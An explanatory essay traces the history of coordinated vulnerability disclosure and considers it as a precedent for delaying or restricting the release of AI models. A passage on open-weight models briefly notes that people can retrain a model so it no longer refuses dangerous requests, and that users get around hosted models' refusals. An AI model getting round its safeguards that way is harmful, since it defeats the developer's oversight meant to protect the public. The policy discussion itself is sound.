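# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a precedent for restraint in releasing AI models

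## What is a software vulnerability, and what can its finder do with it?

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw in software reports it privately to the software's maker, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. The practice grew out of years of conflict between hackers, software makers and the response centres that pass reports between them, and it rests largely on custom, reputation and reward. Since at least 2018, some people who work on artificial intelligence have looked to it as a precedent for deciding whether, when and to whom to release an AI model that could do serious harm.

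### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. Suppose a photo viewer for phones sets aside memory for each image based on the width and height recorded in the file. The programmers forgot to check that these dimensions are correct, and this missing check is the vulnerability. An attacker can make a file whose recorded dimensions are smaller than the actual image, so that the viewer writes past the end of the memory it set aside. A skilled attacker can arrange for the overflow to contain instructions, which the phone then runs.

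*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines a vulnerability as any conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. The causes it recognizes include programmers' mistakes, bad configurations, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. Examples of harm in CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* range from a stranger learning someone's private email address to bodily injury.

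An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a vulnerability. For the photo viewer, it is the doctored image file. If the finder builds an exploit only to show that the flaw is real, such as a picture that makes the phone open its calculator, it is called a proof of concept. A proof of concept differs from other exploits mostly in purpose, which is part of why people argue about whether to publish one.

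The company or project behind the software is the vendor. Its usual remedy is a patch, an update that removes the flaw. A vulnerability for which no patch exists yet is a zero-day. (People in the field use that phrase in other senses too, a confusion that CERT/CC, in *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, tries to clear up.)

Releasing a patch protects nobody by itself, because every phone with the old photo viewer stays vulnerable until its owner updates. The patch gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation by users. Tim Willis of Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, argues that an earlier delay, the "upstream" gap, adds a good deal to the time users spend exposed (Willis, 2025). During this gap, a company that makes a phone's chips may have finished its fix, but the phone makers who build on those chips have yet to pass it on.

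An embargo is the period in which those who know of a vulnerability agree to keep it private. A coordinator is a third party, such as CERT/CC, that passes reports between finders and vendors. Finders turn to a coordinator when a vendor doesn't answer, when the two sides disagree about how serious the flaw is, or when many companies have built the same faulty component into their products. An embargo is harder to keep in this last case because more parties know about the flaw. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties know and as they have to wait longer.

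### The finder's four choices

After someone discovers a vulnerability, everyone who knows about it has to keep deciding what to do and whom else to tell. The finder of the photo viewer's missing check might be a student, a professional researcher or a thief. Any of them can keep quiet, sell the knowledge, publish it at once, or report it privately and publish later.

A finder can keep quiet about a vulnerability. CERT/CC calls this perfectly reasonable in many situations, such as when the finder is busy, someone else is responsible for the code, or the product is near the end of its life. Silence saves the finder effort and spares the vendor the cost and embarrassment of a repair, which is presumably why vendors sometimes prefer it. No new attacker learns of the vulnerability. But users remain as exposed as before to rediscovery, in which someone else finds the same vulnerability independently,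 and they have no way of knowing about the risk.

A finder who sells will usually be dealing with people who want to break into other people's devices, or with traders who supply them. The secret is worth most to such a buyer while the vendor remains ignorant, since a patch would close the way in. So the finder gains money, the buyer gains access, and the buyer's targets lose. Everyone else who runs the photo viewer carries some of the risk as well, because their copies contain the same flaw and nobody is working on a fix. (A vendor may pay for a report too. That payment is a bug bounty, and it belongs with private reporting, because the vendor is paying in order to repair the software.)

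Full disclosure means publishing the details to everyone at once, as early as possible. The vendor typically gets less than a day's notice, or none. Google (2010) summarised a serious argument for it. Attackers may already be using the flaw, in which case publication lets people defend themselves immediately, and it puts pressure on the vendor to hurry. A company with its own security staff can ban the photo viewer from its phones that afternoon. The finder gets credit, and other researchers can learn from the details. Most ordinary users, however, can't do much without a patch, and they now face every attacker who reads about the flaw as well as any who already knew. The risk to them is greatest in an exploit drop, where the finder publishes a working exploit with little or no warning to the vendor.

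Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the vendor time to fix it properly, and then publishes. Users get a patch by the time most attackers learn what was wrong, and the finder still gets credit, though later. But users get no warning during the embargo. If a criminal found the missing check last year, users keep opening dangerous pictures when they might have stopped had they known. The finder also depends on the vendor to act, and a vendor with no date to meet can keep putting off the fix. Many finders therefore set a disclosure deadline, a date on which they will publish whether or not a fix is ready.

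In a 2010 summary, Google compared private reporting with full disclosure and conceded that there was no particular consensus on which was better for users. The answer depends on how often attackers already know about a vulnerability, how quickly vendors fix it, and how quickly users install the fix, all of which can change.

The older term for coordinated disclosure is "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC has sometimes treated the two terms as synonyms and sometimes used "responsible" for a timetable that the finder imposes and "coordinated" for one that the finder and vendor negotiate. Project Zero makes a similar distinction and does not regard its own fixed deadline as coordinated disclosure in the strict sense. The broad sense, which covers both, is more useful for comparison with AI. In this sense, the finder reports the vulnerability privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes.

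### One bug, day by day

Project Zero's deadline is the best-known example of this in practice. From April 2021 the team followed a rule it called "90+30". Vendors had 90 days to produce a patch, and if they did, users had another 30 days to install it before Project Zero published the technical details (Willis, 2021). In November 2026 the team dropped the 30 days and set dates for shortening the 90, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

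Suppose that a Project Zero researcher finds the photo viewer's missing check and reports it to the vendor on Thursday 5 March 2026, day 0. The report contains a detailed technical description and a notice that it is "subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline". By about 12 March, day 7, Project Zero has listed the case on a public page, a step it added in July 2025. The entry gives the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, 3 June, but nothing that would help anyone find the flaw. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* has a real entry of this kind for Apple's macOS Frameworks, with a report date of 30 October 2026 and a deadline of 28 January 2027.

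If the vendor releases a patch on Monday 4 May, day 60, users have 30 days to install it before Project Zero publishes the details on Wednesday 3 June, day 90. Anyone who has installed the patch by then is protected against attacks that use those details.

If the vendor instead does nothing, Project Zero still publishes the same details on Wednesday 3 June, but users have no patch to install. They can stop using the viewer, or refuse pictures from strangers, and wait until embarrassment makes the vendor act.

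The two publication dates coincide only because 60 plus 30 equals 90. Google Project Zero gives worked examples for patches on days 47 and 83. Willis gives one for a vendor that asked for the 14-day grace period, which was open only to vendors who expected to finish their patch by day 104. These examples and the two invented cases show how the rule treated vendors that patched at different speeds.

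| Day of the patch | Day Project Zero publishes details | Days users have to install the patch first |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 77 | 30 |
| 60 | 90 | 30 |
| 83 | 113 | 30 |
| 100, with a grace period | 120 | 20 |
| Never | 90 | None |

Any extra days a vendor took under the grace period came out of its users' 30 days. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw, the limit was 7 days instead of 90.

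Publication after a missed deadline was rare. Google Project Zero (2019, last updated July 2025) reports that of the 2,131 vulnerabilities it had handled under its 90-day deadline over the team's lifetime, it disclosed 95, or about 4.5%, with no patch available to users. The team also maintains that attackers would almost always need to do substantial further work before they could use its proof-of-concept code. Project Zero is assessing its own policy here, and it reports to large vendors more often than a lone student would. Still, its figures suggest that the unpatched photo viewer is the exception, and that the threat of publication was usually enough to get a vulnerability patched before it was disclosed.

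### What kind of rule this is

Project Zero chose its own 90-day period, and other finders can choose 45 days or none. A norm does much to keep finders and vendors roughly in line. A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, which people uphold by approving of those who meet it and disapproving of those who don't. Laws back some norms, such as not stealing, but not others, such as tipping in American restaurants.

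CERT/CC acknowledges that coordinated disclosure has no central authority. It says that its guide is not a standard and that it has no power to make its advice the official way of doing things. It advises people to prefer rewarding good behaviour to punishing bad behaviour. Official bodies have also endorsed coordinated disclosure. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and Japanese and Dutch security centres.

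The dispute over the word "responsible" is a small example of a norm in operation. Vendors said it was irresponsible to publish a flaw without a patch, and finders replied that the irresponsible act was leaving it unfixed. Each side wanted the community to disapprove of the other. CERT/CC came to prefer "coordinated" because "responsible" implied a judgment.

### From bugs to models

The AI models that worry people are stored as very large files of numbers called weights. A model often has billions of weights, which its developer sets by training the model on data. The weights and a fairly small amount of ordinary software determine what the model produces in response to any input. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

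With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send requests and get answers. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, refuse certain requests, close an account, or withdraw the model altogether. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them in private, and alter them, including by training the model further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer can publish a better version later, but it can't recall the copies that people already have. Hosting has weaknesses too, since users find ways around refusals and thieves may steal weights, but it leaves the developer some ways to correct a mistake.

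The hazard of releasing a model depends on how much it adds to what people can already do. A model that explains how locks work adds little to what a library offers, but one that can search thousands of programs for missing checks like the photo viewer's, and write the exploits, gives an unskilled person abilities that used to take years to acquire. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes how attacks get cheaper when AI does work that once needed human labour and expertise, so more people can carry them out, more often and against more targets. The hazard also depends on who receives the model, whether its safeguards still work once they have it, and how well prepared potential victims are. The same bug-hunting model would help the photo viewer's vendor, for example, if the vendor got to use it first.

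People who call for "responsible disclosure" in AI may mean any of three things, and arguments go wrong when people switch from one meaning to another.

They may mean reporting a flaw in a model. For example, someone finds a prompt that makes a hosted chatbot ignore its safety rules, and tells the developer before telling the public. This is close to the software case, with a finder, a vendor and something to fix, but there may not be a clear vendor to notify. CERT/CC once issued a note warning that an attacker could fool any classifier trained by gradient descent by deliberately changing the input. Classifiers are programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories, and gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors. CERT/CC had no obvious party to notify beforehand, because the people who devised the method hadn't deployed any of the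 affected systems, and nobody had a list of those who had.

They may mean holding back research details. For example, a scientist who has found a more effective way to generate false news stories describes the result but leaves out the code or the data. There may be no vendor and no patch to wait for, so it isn't obvious what would end the wait.

Or they may mean delaying or restricting a model. A developer that judges its trained model could do serious harm may hold it back for a time, offer it only as a hosted service, or give some people access before others. One way to do this is staged release, in which the developer releases a model in steps, by size, capability or group of users. Another is early access for defenders, in which people who protect systems get the model before the public does. The developer is withholding a working system that it made itself and that has many legitimate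 uses, whereas a bug report describes one defect in someone else's product. This decision has the most at stake, and the software precedent needs the closest testing here.

Brundage and 25 co-authors from universities, AI companies, and civil-liberties and policy groups had already made this comparison in 2018. They recommended that AI researchers identify best practices in fields with more mature ways of handling technology open to misuse, and they wanted practices from computer security, their example, imported "where applicable". The ideas they proposed to explore included all three kinds of restraint, but only responsible disclosure, which they applied to vulnerabilities in AI systems, came under the heading of learning from the cybersecurity community. Assessing the risks of research before publication and licensing access to systems from a central point came under a separate heading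 about how open AI research should be, which drew on other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. Their case for restricting whole models therefore rested on a wider set of precedents than computer security.

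## How did coordinated disclosure win out over full disclosure?

In October 2000 Elias Levy, who ran the security mailing list Bugtraq, said that full disclosure had gone from an extreme view to the accepted one in ten years (quoted in Lemos, 2000, *CERT to disclose software flaws*, ZDNet). Ten years later private reporting was the more common practice, according to *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010), a post by Google's security team. Both statements are impressions from people in the trade, unsupported by counts. If they are roughly right, many finders changed their habits in between. They agreed to give vendors time, and vendors slowly got used to the idea that finders would publish even if there was no patch.

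### CERT/CC and the private channel

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spreads between computers without any action by their users. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that it got into several thousand computers through weak passwords and known vulnerabilities. CERT/CC started the same year in response to the outbreak, with US government funding, according to O'Reilly's *CERT's Current Process*.

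According to flyingpenguin's blog post *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, people had long traded vulnerabilities in secret before CERT/CC. From 1989, security specialists could discuss new bugs on a private mailing list called Zardoz, but its more nervous members only hinted at what they had found. Some subscribers thought the list was useless without full instructions for exploiting each hole, while others worried about who might get hold of those instructions.

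CERT/CC dealt with this by giving the details only to vendors. Paul Vixie, a programmer whose code had contained the latest major hole that CERT/CC announced, described the usual course of events in *Re: Pro Disclosure* (1994). Attackers find a hole and use it. Eventually a defender notices and tells CERT/CC, which tells the vendors. Some vendors write a patch and others ignore the message. CERT/CC then announces the hole without the details and points to the patches. Vixie wanted the details to come out sooner, but he knew of no way to give them only to defenders, and he thought CERT/CC's approach came closest to doing the least harm.

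Even in this friendly account, attackers know about the hole from the start and some vendors do nothing about it. Critics of CERT/CC complained about this. Bennett Todd (1994) wrote in *Re: Pro Disclosure* that his site no longer reported bugs to CERT/CC. As he saw it, CERT/CC had met its goals once it had secretly told the vendors, and any repair after that was a bonus. A report might never become public, because CERT/CC did not disclose unpatched flaws at the time, as Luening (2000) reported for CNET. CERT/CC's advisories were often too vague for administrators to fix the problem themselves, according to an article in the magazine of USENIX, an association of computing professionals.

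### Bugtraq and the threat of publication

Vixie and Todd were both writing on Bugtraq, which Scott Chasin had started in 1993. Chasin wanted members to discuss in detail what the security holes were in Unix, the family of operating systems that ran much of the early internet, and how to exploit and fix them. He reminded the list's roughly 2,000 other members of this in *FROM THE MODERATOR* (Chasin, 1994). Levy later took over the list under the name Aleph One. In *Usage guidelines for BUGTRAQ* (Aleph One, 1996), he invited members to post exploit programs as well as patches, and to report how vendors had treated them. A vendor that ignored a finder could therefore expect other customers to hear about it.

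The main argument for full disclosure was that vendors fix what is public and neglect the rest. In *Re: Security through obscurity, etc.*, David Miller (1994) defended 8lgm, a group of hackers, after it was attacked for announcing a bug with no fix or workaround. He preferred 8lgm to CERT/CC because he thought its credible threat to publish soon made vendors react, while a report to CERT/CC did nothing to motivate them. Exploits made the threat stronger. Levy told Lemos that some vendors would not try to solve a problem until someone proved that an attacker could use it. The L0pht, a well-known hacker group, made the same point on its website, where it boasted of "making the theoretical practical since 1992" under a line attributed to Microsoft that dismissed a vulnerability as entirely theoretical.

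The other argument was that users had a right to know. System administrators said they could protect their machines better if they knew more about the threats (Route Fifty, 2000). Vixie's account, in which attackers knew about the hole first, helped their case. Publishing vulnerabilities also helped the people who found them. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman count negotiating full-disclosure practice among the ways hackers became respectable professionals.

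The drawback was that anyone could read Bugtraq. *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?* (Shepherd, 2003), a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes the usual sequence. A finder posted complete technical details, often with a proof of concept. Attackers turned these into automatic tools, and people who could not have written such tools downloaded them and used them against targets on the internet more or less at random.

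### The counter-attack

In July 2000, Marcus Ranum gave a keynote speech at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas about "script kiddies", his name for people who attacked computers with tools that others had written. The audience included people who wrote those tools. Ranum ran technology at Network Flight Recorder, which sold intrusion detection software. In his slides, *Script Kiddiez Suck*, Ranum (2000) said that full disclosure was producing hordes of script kiddies without visibly improving software quality or the speed of fixes. He called hacking "amateur terrorism" and wanted to shrink the "gray area" of people who worked on both sides.

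Ranum argued against full disclosure more carefully that October in *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), his column for system administrators in ;login:. Supporters of full disclosure believed that everyone learns from the details of a bug. Ranum replied that most bugs belonged to classes that programmers already knew. The Morris worm had used buffer overruns, the same kind of flaw as the photo viewer's, and programmers were still making that mistake twelve years later. Supporters also thought that a public exploit forces users to install the patch. Ranum cited a survey by the researcher Dan Farmer in which more than 60% of internet sites were running web servers with documented holes. He answered the claim that attackers know about the bugs anyway by saying that a few of them might, but that publication told all the others.

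Farmer's survey is decent evidence that many users do not patch, whatever finders publish, but it does not show whether publication makes vendors write patches. Ranum conceded that the belief that vendors won't act responsibly unless forced was "probably an accurate belief in some cases". He wanted vendors held to account too, but not humiliated by self-appointed critics. He suggested that a finder could tell a newspaper about a cover-up, or warn users two or three weeks ahead to switch off a program. He also predicted that people who wrote attack tools would face expensive civil lawsuits within three years. Five years later, the cases listed in *Software Vulnerabilities* (Cencini, Yu and Chan, 2005) were of a different kind, in which companies and trade bodies took or threatened legal action over what researchers had published or planned to publish.

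The worms of 2001 gave Ranum's side much stronger examples. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server, infected 265,000 computers in its first day, according to Cencini and colleagues. The security company eEye had already published a detailed advisory on the flaw, and critics blamed the company for the worm. That August, Levy (2001) defended eEye in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*. He pointed out that Code Red grew out of an earlier worm, whose author had exploited a different flaw in the same server when no details of that flaw were public, and that Code Red used a more sophisticated method than the one eEye had described. He granted that eEye's announcement had triggered the worm's release, but thought Microsoft's own advisory could have done so just as easily.

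Levy objected to the critics' alternative, a closed group of vendors, security companies and experts who would share the full details while the public learned only that a flaw existed. He thought a group that large was bound to leak, because smaller ones had and because some people at the companies were known to play both sides. It was also unclear who would qualify. CERT/CC's Internet Security Alliance already sold advance notice for $2,500 a year, so in theory a criminal with a business name, a post office box and a website could join. Makers of open-source software couldn't really take part, because anyone can read their updates and work out what was wrong.

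Levy did not show that any criminal had bought a membership, but early notice was in fact for sale. After a run of badly received disclosures in 2002, Internet Security Systems (ISS), another security company, published its own policy, under which it would tell paying subscribers about a vulnerability one day after telling the vendor. Shepherd objected that an attacker could subscribe too and, even without technical details, would learn what kind of flaw to look for and where.

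The best-known attack on full disclosure came two months after Levy's column. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, accused the security community of arming criminals. He named five worms, including Code Red, and wrote that all five exploited flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. He said the worms used the published techniques, in some cases down to the file names. He argued that administrators didn't need this information, any more than someone with a headache needs to know how to cause one before taking an aspirin. He also warned that if openness about vulnerabilities always led to attacks, vendors would have to find other ways to protect their customers.

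Culp and Levy disagree about whether Code Red copied the published method. Levy is more convincing on that case because he describes how the worm's technique differed, while Culp gives no details of it. Identical file names and exploit code would be strong evidence about the other cases. Neither man was neutral, since Culp's employer, Microsoft, had written the web server that Code Red attacked, and Levy's company published the exploits.

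Culp also reported that patches for all these flaws had been available long before the worms, in some cases for a year. This weakens the claim that publishing exploits pushes users to patch. But it also means that the worms would not have been stopped if finders had waited for the patch before publishing everything. Culp's evidence is therefore relevant to whether exploits should be published at all, but is of little help in deciding how long to give a vendor. The two sides were already moving toward agreement on timing, but remained much further apart on exploits.

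Critics answered Culp quickly. *Killing the Messenger*, an eWeek editorial of 29 October 2001, accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes and remarked that it had a response centre but no prevention centre. Shepherd thought Culp was right about most administrators but not all, since some used exploit code to find vulnerable machines on their networks or to check that a patch worked. The worms did change the minds of some people who published exploits. David Litchfield, a researcher who had demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's database server at Black Hat in 2002, later realised that the author of the Slammer worm might have used his code as a template. According to Duo, Litchfield began to question whether publishing sample code was worth it.

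### The compromises

Supporters of disclosure had begun to write down terms for it before any of these worms appeared. Russ Cooper, who ran NTBugtraq, a separate list for Windows flaws, had a policy by July 1999. He checked each report himself, gave the vendor 48 hours to confirm it and up to 14 days to fix it, and let the finder overrule him and publish at any time. The table draws on Cencini and colleagues' comparison of his policy with several later ones.

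| Policy | Vendor's time to reply | When the public learns of the flaw | Exploit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTBugtraq, 1999 | 48 hours, weekends excluded | When a fix is ready, or earlier if the finder insists | No restriction |
| RFPolicy 2.0, 2000 | 5 working days | When a fix is ready, or earlier if the vendor goes silent | Published with everything else |
| CERT/CC, 2000 | No rule | 45 days after the report, patch or no patch | Never |
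| Christey and Wysopal's draft, 2002 | 7 days | On a date that the parties arrange | Vendor may ask for details to wait up to 30 days |
| Organization for Internet Safety, 2004 | 7 days | When a remedy is ready | For 30 days, only to defenders and authorities |

A hacker who called himself rain forest puppy wrote RFPolicy. Vendors had been complaining that finders never gave them a chance or had broken an "unwritten" standard of advance notice, so he wrote one down. He announced it on Bugtraq, saying that he would follow it himself and did not want to push it on anyone else (rain forest puppy, 2000, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*). After receiving more than 400 suggestions, he produced a second version, which he described as less strict about time and stricter about communication (rain forest puppy, 2000, *RFPolicy v2.0*).

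Under rain forest puppy's *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000), the finder emails the vendor, which has five working days to make contact but need not fix anything in that time. Rain forest puppy told vendors who wanted longer that, strictly speaking, they had no right to any time at all. The vendor should then update the finder at least every five working days. The finder should help the vendor reproduce the problem and wait as long as the vendor keeps talking and gives sensible reasons for delay, but may publish if the vendor goes silent. In return, the vendor is supposed to credit the finder, who may otherwise be less patient next time. Rain forest puppy discouraged payment, which could look like extortion; bug bounties came later.

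He had given up immediate publication, but he still wanted the finder to be free to decide. If anything was published, he wanted all the details published, including the exploit, because other researchers could work out what was missing from a partial warning and might not feel bound by his rules.

CERT/CC moved towards his position from the opposite side that October. Its vulnerability team leader, Shawn Hernan, announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October it would publish every vulnerability reported to it, 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) allowed exceptions in either direction. Active attacks, for instance, might bring the date forward, and a flaw in an established standard might put it back. CERT/CC would credit finders unless they preferred not to be named. It would also tell vendors its plans and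 negotiate another date when necessary, but it kept the final decision.

This was a large concession by an organisation that had not previously disclosed unpatched flaws. CERT/CC had accepted the critics' point that a report needs a deadline, but it conceded nothing on exploits, because in its experience they harmed many more people than they helped. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute was unimpressed, telling Government Technology that attackers "don't need 45 days". CERT/CC also had no power over finders. In the week of the announcement, the Bulgarian researcher Georgi Guninski published a flaw in Internet Explorer after giving Microsoft 24 hours. Hernan told Lemos that CERT/CC was trying to "help build an ethos", which was about all it could do. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the same 45-day terms.

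In February 2002, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed a more official process to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Christey worked at MITRE, a non-profit that maintains the standard list of known vulnerabilities, and Wysopal at @stake, a security company that had absorbed much of the L0pht. Their draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002), required a vendor to acknowledge a report within 7 days, send an update every 7 days, and try to fix the flaw within 30 days. A finder who couldn't reach the vendor was supposed to go to a coordinator. When the fix was ready, the parties would agree on a publication date, and the vendor could then ask for a grace period of up to 30 days before the release of details that would help someone write an exploit.

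They withdrew it within weeks. McWilliams (2002) reported on 18 March that they did so because some IETF members thought the document out of place in a body that deals with technical protocols. According to eWeek's *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*, critics also found its definition of responsible disclosure too narrow, and some thought the wording let vendors discourage disclosure. Christey (2002), in *Re: it's all about timing*, was still defending the 30 days that August. He stressed that a finder could publish if the vendor was unresponsive, but admitted he knew of no good statistics on how long vendors needed. When Guninski refused to hand his discoveries early to CERT/CC or to Levy's company, Christey (2002) replied that the next version would only suggest using a coordinator.

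Vendors wrote their own guidelines. Culp had promised that Microsoft would work towards an industry-wide consensus, and in September 2002 Microsoft, Oracle, Symantec, ISS, @stake and others formed the Organization for Internet Safety. Cencini and colleagues were surprised that the group had not invited researchers or users to join. Its guidelines required vendors to answer within 7 days and report progress every 7 days, much as the failed draft had. If a vendor stayed silent, the finder sent a second request, waited 3 days, and could then bring in a coordinator or an arbitrator. Advisories came out only when a remedy was ready. For the next 30 days, the full exploit information went only to people who defended systems, protected critical infrastructure or enforced the law, an arrangement close to the closed group Levy had warned about, but with a time limit.

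Vendors had thus accepted that they owed finders prompt answers and that the public would eventually get the details, but not publication without a patch. *The Realities of Disclosure*, a SecurityFocus opinion piece, called "responsible" a public-relations label. It objected to an arrangement that barred finders from even discussing their find for 30 days, and compared the result to a black hole. Todd had made much the same complaint about CERT/CC in 1994.

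### People who refused the terms

Some supporters of full disclosure thought that Bugtraq had become less committed to it. In July 2002 Len Rose and John Cartwright opened a rival mailing list called Full Disclosure. Rose (2002), in *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure*, recalled that Bugtraq had once stood for immediate publication, complained that it had changed for the worse, and offered a list without a moderator. Symantec, a security vendor, bought Bugtraq the next month, and many people assumed the sale had prompted the new list. Cartwright (2013), in *The [Full-Disclosure] FAQ*, says the timing was a coincidence.

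Cartwright's own view was milder than the list's name suggests. He didn't think publishing every bug was a good thing, and he could accept a finder who kept quiet. But he believed in "all or nothing", meaning that anyone who chose to disclose a bug publicly should supply all the necessary details. He objected to advisories that gave only some of them, the form that CERT/CC and the vendors' group preferred.

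Other hackers, in the anti-security movement, wanted no one to publish vulnerabilities or exploits that were not yet public. On their website, anti.security.is, by Duo's account, they described each exploit posted to Bugtraq as "a digital holocaust" and accused security companies of frightening people into buying products. Ranum had also complained about script kiddies and researchers who used disclosure to promote themselves, but he begged anyone who found a flaw to work with the vendor to get it fixed. Shepherd observed that malicious hackers already kept their discoveries to themselves until the secret leaked.

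Cencini and colleagues judged in 2005 that most researchers, users and vendors seemed to prefer responsible disclosure, a compromise between these groups' positions, though no single version of it had won general acceptance. Full disclosure kept some followers. Cartwright's list eventually closed, but a successor replaced it, and in August 2026 the researcher Jonathan Brossard announced the revival of Bugtraq at the DEF CON hacker conference, according to a Bugtraq press release (2026).

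### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

By 2010 private reporting was common enough that finders worried about vendors abusing it. Evans and six colleagues on Google's security team wrote that more and more vendors were invoking "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years. Attackers often rediscovered these flaws in the meantime, using the same tools as honest researchers. The group sided with finders in the dispute over the word "responsible". One of them, Tavis Ormandy, had published a Windows flaw that June after giving Microsoft only a few days' notice.

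They proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. Google's researchers could set a deadline to suit the difficulty of the repair, shorten it if attackers already knew of the bug, and publish an analysis if the vendor missed the date. Google expected others to treat its own products the same way. In September the team added that it did not mean the deadline as a punishment. It thought that after about 60 days, users were better off knowing enough to decide for themselves whether to switch something off. Bugtraq's members had also argued that users had a right to know, but wanted them told immediately.

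The same year, Microsoft dropped the disputed word, which implied a judgment of finders, and renamed its policy "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Duo's description suggests that the substance changed less than the name. Finders were still supposed to report privately, work out a plan with the vendor, and publish when the vendor released its update. If the vendor did not respond, an advisory with limited details was supposed to come out even without a patch. Microsoft had not agreed to a fixed date for publication.

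Google supplied the deadline through Project Zero, a team it founded in 2014, which gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. According to a later note on the 2010 post, Google's general policy moved from the 60 days it had first proposed to 90 in February 2015. Vendors could not count on more time than that. Early in 2015, Google published the details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's patch was due, whereas Microsoft's policy would have had the finder wait. By then the companies agreed on private reporting and eventual publication, but still disagreed about who should set the date.

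The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 29147 in 2014, and Microsoft was among those who worked on it. It covers how a vendor should receive reports and tell the public about fixes, while a companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how the vendor handles a report internally. Both are mainly for vendors, whereas Christey and Wysopal's draft also covered how finders should behave. In 2000, rain forest puppy had advised finders who couldn't locate the right contact to write to security@, support@, info@ and two other addresses at the company, whether or not they existed. The 2014 standard made the vendor responsible for giving finders a way to submit reports.

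## What happens to researchers who publish exploits without warning?

No central authority punishes researchers who publish exploits without warning, so supporters of coordinated disclosure rely largely on disapproval. A researcher who publishes before the vendor has had a fair chance to fix the flaw can expect colleagues to think less of them, and may lose work or friends.

In most of the six cases compared below, the publisher drew plenty of criticism but carried on much as before. The group treated most harshly said it had waited until the vulnerability was fixed.

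| Publisher | What came out | Warning to the vendor | Attacks | What happened to the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavis Ormandy, 2010 | A Windows XP flaw, with a proof of concept | Four or five days | Yes, within weeks | Criticism; he stayed at Google |
| Goatse Security, 2010 | News that AT&T's website had leaked iPad owners' email addresses | None directly | The hole was already closed, according to the group | Criticism, then prosecution |
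| SandboxEscaper, 2018–19 | A series of Windows zero-days, with exploits | None | Yes, within days of the first | Microsoft later hired her |
| A researcher on GitHub, 2021 | A proof of concept for Microsoft Exchange flaws | Patches were already out | Already under way | GitHub removed the code |
| Nightmare Eclipse, 2026 | At least ten Microsoft zero-days | None for the first six, according to Microsoft | Yes, within days | GitHub and GitLab bans |
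| A researcher using aliases, 2026 | 33 alleged zero-days in N-able's N-central | None | Yes, within days | Condemnation by N-able |

All six had already decided to publish, so we can't tell from their cases how many other people held back for fear of what colleagues would think. Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) reports that hundreds of researchers work with the company through coordinated disclosure each year. Some of them might publish at once if nobody minded. But Microsoft also offers them payment and public credit, and nobody has separated the effect of those rewards from the effect of shame.

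### Two disputes in one week

In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, an engineer at Google, told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows XP that let attackers take over a computer through its web browser. He published the details and a proof of concept five days later according to *Responsible Disclosure Remains in Murky Waters* (Prince, 2010), or four days later according to CRN's *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?*

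Microsoft objected that the vendor is best placed to understand the cause of a flaw, and that attackers could easily get around the temporary fix Ormandy had suggested. Ormandy replied that Microsoft would have ignored him if he had reported the flaw without a working exploit. Attackers were using the flaw before the end of the month. Microsoft released a patch in July, which was fast, though nobody can know how long it would have taken without the pressure.

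Some of Ormandy's critics shared his view of vendors. Oliver Lavery, research director at the security company nCircle, objected to the timing of the publication, telling CRN it was a "questionable move" because the public could do nothing to help itself. In the same article he called full disclosure "absolutely necessary", because vendors fix flaws to protect their reputations and need the threat of publication to make them do so.

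Ormandy did not reject private reporting in general. He had recently reported several flaws to Adobe and waited for the fixes. Andrew Storms, also of nCircle, speculated to Prince that rivalry between Google and Microsoft might explain why Ormandy treated Microsoft differently, though Ormandy said he was acting for himself. Later that summer he put his name to Google's proposal for a 60-day limit. Microsoft's disapproval evidently did him little harm at Google, and it may even have helped his standing among researchers who were tired of slow vendors.

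The other dispute that week concerned a group called Goatse Security, which found that AT&T's website exposed the email addresses of iPad 3G owners. The group wrote a program that collected 114,000 of them. It admitted that it had not contacted AT&T directly, but said it had made sure the hole was closed before going public. By its own account, then, its timing protected users more than Ormandy's had.

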